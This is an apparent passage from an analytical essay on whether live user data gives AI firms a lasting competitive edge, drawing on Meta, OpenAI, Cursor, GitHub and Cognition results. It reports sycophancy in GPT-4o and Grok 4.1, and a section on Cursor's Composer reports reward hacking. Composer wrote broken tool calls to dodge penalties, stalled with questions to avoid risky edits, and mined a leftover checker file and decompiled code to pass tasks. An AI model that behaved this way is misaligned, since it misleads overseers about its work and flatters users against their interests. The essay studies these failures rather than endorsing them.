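Annotators' preferences can fail in the same way if a firm optimises for them too hard. When version 12 of Meta's character model replied to user prompts, it won 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons, the highest rate in the project, but users sent fewer messages. On conversations with internal testers its win rate was only 43.7%, which the team later recognised as a warning. The team decided to keep future win rates below 65%. Nie and colleagues write that later versions respected this limit, but their own results put version 14 at 68.1%, and version 14 had the best breadth of all. Both versions exceed the limit,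 so it can't distinguish Meta's worst update from one of its best, as the live test could.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Live tests also miss some problems. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, which researchers call sycophancy.

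OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, such as fresher data and better use of memory, each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

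*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a ChatGPT update that won its A/B test. Of the handful of candidates OpenAI tested, users preferred this one's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off, but managers released it because of the test results. OpenAI later went back to the March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too flattering.

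This episode is evidence both for and against the data flywheel. In its favor, it is the strongest public sign that training on user feedback can bring people back more often. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) quotes someone who worked on the model and called the rise in daily users "a 'wow' bump". It also reports that in December 2025, with Google gaining ground, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", so he evidently thought those signals were an asset for OpenAI.

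But the advantage seems to have been in making models more likeable. The blogger ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes further passages of the same article on how the training worked. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained its models on their choices. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices did not improve much on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. Meta's character models similarly showed large gains in engagement but little or no improvement in mathematics.

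OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less inclined to validate whatever users told it, and some of them complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A firm that relies on a data flywheel may find that flattery, which it has promised to avoid, is the quickest way to keep users supplying data.

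### Which parts of the recipe need users

Most of Meta's reward came from the judgments of hired annotators, and an entrant can hire annotators too. Two later production studies also took their rewards from sources other than users.

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer searches on RedNote, a Chinese social media app. They used users' queries as prompts and based the rewards on fixed rules and on AI judges that experts had checked against their own ratings. To prevent reward hacking, they multiplied a usefulness score by the geometric mean of scores for essentials such as factual accuracy, instead of adding the two. If there were three essentials and one fell from 1 to 0.1 with the others at 1, the mean would drop to 0.46, and even a very useful answer would lose more than half its reward. In a live test, the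 new model raised RedNote's measure of useful reading by 1.03% and reduced repeat searches by 2.81%.

xAI also used AI models as judges when it trained Grok 4.1 for style, personality and helpfulness. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that the new model won 64.78% of blind comparisons with its predecessor over two weeks of live traffic. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the sycophancy rate in xAI's own tests rose from 0.07 to 0.19 or 0.23, depending on whether the model reasons before answering. The rate of deception, which xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines as knowingly making false statements, also rose slightly. Training on thumbs-up data is evidently not the only way a model can become more sycophantic, and training with AI judges can produce a model that beats its predecessor on live traffic. xAI doesn't say how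 much better or worse the model would have done if it had been trained with users' ratings.

In some products, the useful user reactions belong to the business that buys the AI service rather than to the AI developer. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that drafts replies for customer-support staff. The staff choose between two drafts, record whether they used one and why, and point out missing information. In a pilot in the United States, the drafts became 8.4% more helpful, staff used them 4.5% more often, and the time between retraining rounds fell from months to weeks. The method doesn't depend on who made the underlying model, so a business like Airbnb could in principle take its records to an entrant.

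Meta's users also provided two things that are harder to replace with money. One is a supply of real conversations with the latest model, for annotators to judge and the model to train on. The other is the A/B test itself, which is valuable even if no user's message enters a training set.

The intervals in Meta's results allow a rough estimate of how many users a firm needs for testing, because their width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. An entrant with a hundredth of Meta's users could put half of them on each model, where Meta put a tenth. Its sample would then be a twentieth of Meta's, and its intervals about 4.5 times as wide. It would still detect the jumps in depth in versions 11 and 13, but it would miss version 12's decline and most of the gains of a few percent, so it would sometimes keep a bad update and discard a good one. Over many rounds, that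 could slow its progress considerably. The handicap shrinks quickly as the entrant grows, since a firm with a tenth of Meta's users could test on half of Meta's sample.

### What engagement measures

Meta counts another message as success, while RedNote counts another search as failure. Both choices are reasonable, because people talk to an AI character for the conversation, whereas someone looking up a train time wants to finish quickly. For a general assistant, another message could indicate success or failure. A user who sends six messages about a cover letter may be enjoying the help or may still be waiting for a usable draft. Meta's measure of depth would rate an assistant that needed six messages to produce that draft above one that needed two.

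Depth also leaves out people who were not active, so a model that drove casual users away would raise the average among those who stayed. Breadth partly guards against this, and both measures rose in version 13. But a week is too short to show whether people tire of a character or whether heavy use is good for them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, and that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use it more.

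Companies that sell AI for work face a stricter test than those that sell chat products, because a programmer, for example, can see whether the code runs. The coding tool Cursor also updates a model from live use, so it is a better place to look for gains in ability.

### What these tests leave open about competition

In each test, Meta randomly assigned users to one of two Meta models inside a Meta app. The results therefore show how much more people used a product they already had. They don't show that anyone switched from a rival's product, which a data flywheel between firms requires.

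The tests also did not compare a firm that has user data with one that lacks it. At least after launch, the older model in each pair had also learned from Meta's traffic. To measure the incumbent's advantage, a researcher would train two copies of one base model with the same annotation budget, one on real users' conversations and the other on conversations with paid testers, and then let people choose between them. No company has published such a test. The comparison of recent and older prompts comes closest, but both sides had data from real users.

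Deeper engagement could feed the loop without any new users, because people who chat more produce more data. Version 13's users sent roughly a fifth more messages. On the invented learning curve used earlier, a fifth more data would reduce a product's shortfall by about 5%. Meta would probably gain less, because it already discards most of its traffic. Its progress was limited by how many conversations it could usefully annotate and train on, and extra messages don't raise that limit.

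There is little public evidence on whether better chat models win users from competitors. *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati) reports that ChatGPT usage used to surge whenever OpenAI made a big upgrade to the underlying model, but that some employees later noticed a worrying change in how people reacted to improvements. If casual users have stopped noticing when a model gets smarter, both an incumbent that improves its model and an entrant that builds a better one will gain fewer of them.

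## Tests on live users of coding tools

A programmer's reactions to an AI model are easier to interpret than a chat user's. Only about one message in a thousand from Meta's chatbot gets a heart, whereas a code editor records whether the programmer accepts each suggestion. The editor can check later whether the accepted code is still there. Many projects also have automated tests, short programs that check whether the code gives the right results.

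Test results are the clearest of these signals, but they give incumbents little advantage because any firm can run tests on its own computers. A firm can learn which suggestions programmers accept and keep only from programmers who are writing code.

Even acceptance can be a misleading measure of how useful a suggestion is. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts code, originally tuned its assistant Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this can favour many short, simple suggestions. Programmers will nearly always accept a closing bracket, for example, but it saves them almost no work. The team therefore began to count the characters that programmers accepted and kept, and a new model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Kept code is an imperfect measure too, because people sometimes keep a bug they haven't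 noticed or delete good code after a change of plan.

### How Cursor trained its autocomplete

Cursor is a code editor from a company of the same name. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The model runs every time someone types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day.

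Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company used acceptances and rejections as rewards for reinforcement learning. In their simplified example, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer will accept with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

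A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The model's average reward is highest if it shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Other developers have handled unwanted suggestions with a separate filter. According to Jackson and colleagues, Copilot in 2022 used a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to show nothing when a suggestion would probably be unwanted. Releasing each new version and collecting enough user reactions for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

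The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would again accept about 30, but they would reject only 49 instead of 70. Programmers benefited from fewer interruptions, but the model was hardly writing more of their code unless the accepted suggestions had also become longer.

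### Similar gains without live feedback

GitHub got a very similar result for a Copilot feature called next edit suggestions, without using live reactions as a reward. The table compares each new model with the one it replaced. The last column multiplies the two changes to estimate the effect on the number of accepted suggestions.

| Model | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
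|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub first trained a model on pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. The model was worse than an ordinary language model. It tended not to edit unfinished code, because pull requests leave out the half-written lines and abandoned attempts that make up most of editing. The team then recorded volunteers inside the company as they worked. A small, carefully chosen set of these recordings produced better models than a larger, less selective set.

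The team later added reinforcement learning, in which a large reasoning model judged each suggested edit, and training data generated by larger models. GitHub's customers helped mainly by complaining that the tool made too many suggestions and by taking part in A/B tests. GitHub tried nearly thirty candidate models over the summer of 2025, but none was good enough to replace the May model. A firm with few users would have had more trouble telling that these candidates weren't worth releasing.

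Recordings of what users do also have an advantage over their reactions to suggestions. Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds (*Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*, 2026) trained a model to predict where in a file a programmer would make the next change. They replayed recorded sessions and turned every cursor movement into a training example. In an A/B test, programmers wrote 23% more code through suggestions with this model than with the standard one, though they rejected distant suggestions more often. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward predictions close to where the cursor went, which reduced rejections and further increased the code written through suggestions.

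A recording shows what the programmer did next, so a firm can use it to score the guesses of any later model, whereas a rejection applies only to the suggestion the programmer saw. An entrant could pay programmers to make such recordings, as long as they work on a realistic variety of projects.

The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained on the prompts, code snippets and feedback of users on free and individual paid plans unless they opt out. GitHub's chief product officer said that training on data from Microsoft's employees had already raised acceptance rates. The policy excludes business and enterprise customers, so even GitHub cannot train on much of the commercial work done in its product.

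Zed, a much smaller editor, improved its prediction model with far less data. The first version learned from about 500 hand-picked examples. Users accepted suggestions from the second, Zeta2, at a 30% higher rate, according to Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up*. daily.dev's *Best of Zed April 2026* (2026) reports that users who opted in while working on open-source projects supplied 250,000 to 300,000 training requests a week. Zeta2 learned to imitate the answers that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet wrote to them. Zed also changed the base model and gave Zeta2 more information about the surrounding code, so more data can explain only part of the improvement.

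Cursor's Tab handles about 2.8 billion requests a week, around ten thousand times Zed's figure. The gap in usable data is smaller, because Cursor's figure counts all requests and Zed's counts only those it can train on. Acceptance rates from different editors aren't comparable, so they can't establish which company has the better model. But the results show that a small company can greatly improve its own model by combining modest amounts of user data with a stronger model's answers. Zed's next update, Zeta2.1, brought a much smaller gain. Zed reports that it was faster and cut explicit rejections by 4.1%, but raised acceptance by only 0.51%.

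### Training a coding agent on its users

Autocomplete is a narrow task, so Cursor's agent, Composer, is a better test of whether live feedback improves more general abilities. Composer reads files, edits them and runs commands to carry out a request. Cursor mainly trains it in simulated coding environments, where a copy of the software responds to the model's commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that these simulations imitate the computer well but the user badly. A model that plays the user makes mistakes, so Composer may learn to please an unrealistic user.

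In March 2026, Cursor described how it trains Composer on real users as well. Each cycle starts by collecting billions of tokens from people's work with the current version. Software converts their reactions into rewards, which the training program uses to adjust the model's parameters. Cursor then runs the new version through several sets of tests, including CursorBench, its own collection of programming tasks. If the scores haven't dropped significantly, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can update the model several times a day.

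Cursor reports these changes from A/B tests on an earlier version, Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

These gains are modest. If users had been keeping 80% of edits, a 2.28% increase would bring that to about 82%. If 10% of their follow-ups had expressed dissatisfaction, the new figure would be 9.7%. Part of that drop may come from the faster responses. Cursor gives no confidence intervals and doesn't say how many users or training cycles the results cover. The number of cycles matters because a 2% gain would be impressive after three updates, but after three hundred it would suggest that further training with this method would improve the model very little.

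### Why the data must be fresh and the batches large

Both of Cursor's systems use policy gradient methods, a form of reinforcement learning in which the direction that increases average reward is the average of

reward × ∇ log p(action | situation),

where ∇ log p is the change in the parameters that would most quickly make that action more likely. The average has to cover the actions that the current model would take, in the proportions in which it would take them. Reactions to an older version come from a different mix of actions and can therefore push the model in the wrong direction.

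Jackson and colleagues give over-correction as a reason to keep Composer's data on-policy, or nearly so. Suppose Tab often suggests comments that programmers reject, and an update fixes this so that it suggests comments only when programmers want them. The log from before the update still contains thousands of rejected comments. Training on them again would discourage comments further, and Tab might stop suggesting them altogether.

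Large batches are necessary because individual reactions are noisy. Programmers delete edits for many reasons unrelated to quality. If users normally keep 80% of edits, a firm needs roughly 4,000 edits from each of two versions to distinguish the full 2.28% gain from chance. A gain a tenth as large requires about 400,000 from each. The same noise makes training difficult, because each update is based on a small average improvement in reactions that mostly depend on other things.

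The need for fresh data helps entrants, because nobody can build up a valuable stock of old reactions, but the need for large batches hurts them. A firm with a hundredth of Cursor's traffic would take up to 500 hours, or three weeks, to collect the same batch. Its data would still be on-policy if it left the model unchanged while it waited, but it could make only about 17 updates a year, while Cursor could make 1,750.

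The entrant's disadvantage is therefore that it updates more slowly, and how much that matters depends on how quickly the gains from further updates run out. If most of the benefit comes from the first twenty updates, the entrant will be about a year behind. If every update keeps helping, it will fall further behind each year and be slower to respond when people start using agents in new ways.

Longer tasks may change this balance. Users now typically react within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours between messages. Each user would then react less often, so a firm would need more users to fill a batch of the same size. However, a user's judgment of finished work is a clearer signal than a judgment of a single edit, so smaller batches might be enough.

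### How Composer learned to avoid penalties

Real-time training gives a model many opportunities for reward hacking, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects reactions and turns them into rewards. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to write broken tool calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because this avoided the penalty that a real attempt would probably have earned. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

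The other case was harder to spot because the behaviour often looked sensible. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it was not penalised for making none. It began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Cursor does want the model to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward did not penalise asking too often. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply. Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stabilise it.

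Meta's experiment with hearts had the opposite effect. Its models asked about half as many follow-up questions. Neither company's reward measured whether a particular question was useful, and more users would not have changed that.

Jackson and colleagues argue that models have a harder time getting away with cheating when they serve real users than in a simulation, because people notice when the work isn't done. This is true only if the reward reflects users' displeasure. A programmer who received a broken tool call was presumably annoyed, but Cursor's software discarded the example. Experience running such a system may therefore be a separate advantage for incumbents. Entrants can learn from published mistakes like this one, but they will probably have to discover others themselves.

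### What else improved Composer

Composer became much better at programming in 2026, and most of the improvement that Cursor has explained came from sources other than live feedback. Both Composer 2, released in March, and Composer 2.5, released in May, start from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's published scores, in percent, are:

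| Model | CursorBench-3 | CursorBench 3.1 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | – | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | – | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | – | 63.2 | 79.8 | 69.3 |

SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench are public benchmarks of software repair and command-line tool use. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) credits two stages of training for Composer 2's gains. In the first, the team continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large dataset, mostly code. In a smaller experiment with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the team varied the amount of this training. The versions that got better at predicting code also earned higher rewards in the next stage.

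That next stage was reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. Composer attempted each problem several times in a copy of Cursor's software, and training favoured the attempts that scored best. Extra rewards encouraged good coding style and clear communication, and penalties discouraged faults such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. The model's scores on CursorBench rose steadily during this training. The technical report doesn't list rewards from live users as part of the training method.

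Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5, because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one way to make these tasks. An agent deletes one feature from working software that has a large set of tests, while keeping the rest functional. Composer then has to rebuild the feature, and the original tests check its work. No user has to request the feature or judge the result, so an entrant with access to suitable code could produce such tasks too.

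Cursor also found a way to correct individual mistakes in a long session. If Composer tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the training software inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and measured how this changed the model's probabilities. Training then moved the model's probabilities without the reminder towards those it had with the reminder. This resembles Kleine Buening and colleagues' method for learning from a user's next message, except that Cursor's software supplies the hint.

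Synthetic tasks also led to reward hacking. In one, Composer found a leftover file from a program that checks code for errors, worked out its format and recovered details of the function it was supposed to rebuild. In another, it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught both with automated monitoring.

Live data probably explains little of the rise in Composer's benchmark scores. Composer 2 improved on Kimi K2.5 by 25 points on CursorBench-3, and the continued pretraining and simulated tasks described in the technical report can account for that gain. The announcement of Composer 2.5 likewise explains its gains without mentioning live training. Cursor may also have lost some of what Composer 1.5 had learned from users, because it started training Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5's parameters. Such losses would be rarer if a pretraining cap led firms to change base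 models less often.

Benchmarks can miss what live training improves most, because a fixed test does not measure whether a programmer keeps the code a week later or finds the agent's explanations irritating. Cursor could measure the contribution of live data by freezing one copy of Composer 2.5, training another on users for a month, and comparing the two in an A/B test. Its results for Composer 1.5 are the closest published evidence, and they suggest a gain of a few percent.

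Deployment data can also help indirectly, by showing a firm which tasks to simulate. The technical report describes a mix of training problems that reflects the product's most common uses. CursorBench comes from real sessions by Cursor's own engineers. Its median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and has a description only 390 characters long. To build a test like this, a company needs some programmers who use its agent every day, but not millions of customers. Logs can also serve as ordinary training text. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that SpaceX, which has owned Cursor since August 2026, used them this way for Grok 4.5.

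### How rivals' models compare

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trained a competing model on carefully filtered tasks. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-1.7* that the model beat Composer 2.5 on three benchmarks. But it also started from a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7, which already beat Composer 2.5 on two of them.

| Benchmark | Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-1.7 |
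|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 25.6% | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 76.0% | 72.7% | 81.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 71.6% | 73.5% | 77.8% |

These figures come from a competitor, and FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cognition gives Composer 2.5 a score of 71.6%, eight points below Cursor's figure. Cursor's score for Kimi K2.5 on the same benchmark is also eight points below Moonshot's. The software around a model, which supplies its tools and instructions, can affect its score as much as several months of training. Some independent evidence suggests that Composer 2.5 is strong. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the model third on its index of coding agents. But that ranking doesn't show how much users contributed, and every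 result from live use in this field comes from a company that sells the tool.

Cognition's next model shows how much a better starting point can matter. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-1.7 scored 42.0% on FrontierCode, while Kimi K3, the larger model from which SWE-2 started, scored 44.2% before Cognition trained it. A competitor could therefore have matched SWE-1.7, on this benchmark at least, by switching to Kimi K3 without training it further. Moonshot had already post-trained Kimi K3 extensively for programming, so the improvement can't be attributed to pretraining alone. Still, a pretraining cap would make such jumps rarer, and a firm behind in post-training would have fewer chances to catch up by adopting a new base model.

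Cognition raised the score to 50.0% with its own training, for which it tripled the number of simulated environments. It also describes a "flywheel" that runs without users, in which earlier versions of SWE-2 helped strengthen the programs that check solutions, which Cognition then used to train later versions.

Users did help Cognition simply by pointing out a problem, as they did with NVIDIA's assistant. They complained that SWE-1.7 spent too long studying code before changing anything. Cognition trained SWE-2 with a penalty for the cost of each attempt. At its medium setting, SWE-2 typically makes its first edit after 18 steps, compared with 48 for SWE-1.7. Cognition attributes the change partly to the penalty and partly to the model being better at identifying which code matters.

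## How far post-training can improve a fixed base model

Under a pretraining cap, firms could rarely jump ahead by switching to a better base model, as Cognition did, so their progress would depend more on how far they could improve the one they had. User data will have little left to add if post-training soon hits a limit, but if post-training can keep improving the same base model for years, a lead from user data could keep growing.

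### Training curves with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to measure how a model improves as reinforcement learning continues. They gave a model with 8 billion parameters about 52,000 mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. At regular intervals they tested it on another 1,000 problems from the same collection. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve,

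R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. M is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely and put the performance ceiling at 64.5%. When they fitted a power law to the same run instead, the ceiling was 100% or 74%, depending on how much of the early training they left out. It is therefore clearer that progress slows than where it would stop.

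The ceiling depends on how the post-training is done as well as on the base model. With one method, calculating the model's output probabilities at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches raised it too. Other choices, such as how to normalise the rewards, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Entrants can copy published methods, but a firm with better secret methods could have a higher ceiling than a rival with the same base model.

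An entrant with little traffic can either wait for enough user reactions to fill a large batch or update more often with small ones. If training on live users behaves like Khatri and colleagues' experiments, small batches may give better results at first but level off at lower performance.

A larger base model had a much higher performance ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. A cap that kept base models small would therefore limit what post-training could achieve.

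In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained 63 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They could describe their results without a ceiling on performance, because each tenfold increase in data or compute cut a given model's error rate by a roughly constant proportion. Larger models learned more from the same data, but this benefit grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. The two studies may describe different parts of the same curve, since Khatri and colleagues trained for much longer, going through a similar number of problems many times.

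### Better reliability or new abilities

A model's pass rate can rise because it has learned to solve new problems or because it more often solves problems it could already solve some of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these two causes by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt will solve it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

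Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training then raises the first probability to 90% but reduces the second to zero. The average chance of solving a problem at least once rises from 16% to 45% with one attempt, but falls from about 96% to 50% with 128 attempts. The model is now more useful to someone who asks once, but it can solve only one of the two problems.

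Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the base model's reasoning on 25 questions it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

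In "Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025), Yue et al. concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what current reinforcement learning can achieve. Even if they are right, the trained models they tested were far below that bound. They compared six training algorithms, and in each case the share of problems the trained model solved on one attempt was more than 40 points below the share the base model solved at least once in 256 attempts. A firm that closed half of that gap would have a much better product, even if its model learned to solve no new problems.

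Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training on a wider range of tasks can uncover strategies that the base model lacks. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu and Diao's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 chip-hours, and it rivalled larger models on some benchmarks.

Later work suggests that both sides are partly right. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Most often, the trained model did better than the base model with one attempt and worse with 1,024, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a task that Qwen rarely solved before training, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

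Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to identify the strategy used in each answer to 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, for example, the base model always compared every pair of items, while the trained model usually used a faster search.

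Such strategies may not be new to the model. If the base model used a strategy in 5% of its answers, the strategy would be absent from all 16 answers 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, training can increase the number of problems solved within a fixed number of attempts just by making rare strategies more common.

The usual reinforcement learning methods learn nothing from a problem if every attempt at it fails, because they have no better attempt to reinforce. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the debate, describes a consensus that training may produce new behaviour near the edge of what a base model can do. Deployment data probably includes many tasks close to that edge, because users stop asking for things that never work and ask for slightly more when something does.

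### Data that extend the gains

Khatri and colleagues used a fixed set of training problems and left the effect of more data to future work. Some of the slowdown they measured could come from running out of useful problems, because their method drops a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time.

Training on harder problems can restart progress after a model stops improving. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes how to combine existing mathematics problems into harder ones. After training a small Qwen model on 12,000 ordinary problems, the researchers continued with combinations of two, which improved its results on a 2024 American mathematics competition by 9.7%. Combinations of three added another 2% across all their tests. The first plateau was therefore not the limit of the base model, and the researchers got past it without data from users.

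A firm may not need many separate problems. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant but repeated smaller sets of problems more often. Using each problem 25 times did no significant harm, but using it 100 times led to overfitting. In mathematics, at least, a firm with 1/25 as many problems as its rival could do nearly as well.

Training on one subject may do little for others. Tan and colleagues found that mathematics training barely improved programming and science scores, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. A general assistant needs data on each kind of work people give it, and a firm with a wide range of customers is more likely to have that data.

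He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the value of different kinds of variety for training agents. They varied the number of tasks, the number of environments (the software and tools in which an agent works) and the number of attempts at each task. For each, they fitted the curve

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞,

where L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, D is the amount of data and L∞ is what would remain with unlimited data of that kind. The exponent α shows how quickly the rest of the loss falls. These are their results for mathematics and code with a Qwen model of 8 billion parameters, with the effect of a tenfold increase worked out from each exponent:

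| What increases | Exponent | Effect of a tenfold increase on the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | −61% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | −45% |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | −22% |

Environments had the highest exponent and repeated attempts the lowest in all 21 combinations of model, method and subject that He and colleagues tested. They also found an exponent of 0.44 for adding new codebases, apps and websites, and 0.28 for changing the tools inside existing ones. When there were few environments, adding tasks hardly helped.

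A coding company with many customers sees a wide variety of codebases. These results suggest that this is the best kind of data, more useful than a thousand extra sessions on the same few programs. Entrants can build environments from public code, but they cannot see the private software that companies use internally. Incumbents often can't train on it either. GitHub, for example, excludes its business customers' data from training.

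Real data may also determine how much synthetic data a firm can use. He et al. estimate that synthetic tasks can outnumber real ones by about 3.4 to 1 before training starts to deteriorate, and synthetic environments can outnumber real ones by about 9.4 to 1. If these ratios hold for commercial models, a firm with more real tasks could also use more synthetic ones. But the study used public benchmarks rather than user logs, and its programming environments came from only 11 codebases. Composer 2.5's large increase in synthetic tasks suggests that a firm with good automatic checks can gain a lot from such tasks.

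### How new base models erase a lead

The finance company Bloomberg trained a language model, BloombergGPT, on its large collection of financial data. In a talk summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the business professor Kartik Hosanagar said that BloombergGPT beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on financial tasks, but that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overtook it within a year. He concluded that general models improve too quickly for a single round of training on private data to give a lasting advantage.

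By that reasoning, a cap on pretraining would make data advantages last longer. If OpenAI had been unable to train anything larger than GPT-3, BloombergGPT might have stayed ahead in finance for years. Bloomberg is an imperfect example because it used its data in pretraining and had no stream of user reactions to keep improving the model. Hosanagar thinks a firm with such a stream can have a lasting advantage even while general models improve.

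A firm that switches to a new base model also loses some of what it has learned from users. It can reuse stored requests and tests, but not the changes that training made to the old model's parameters. The same data may also affect the new model differently. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on identical mathematics problems, the two models' scores on many other subjects moved in opposite directions.

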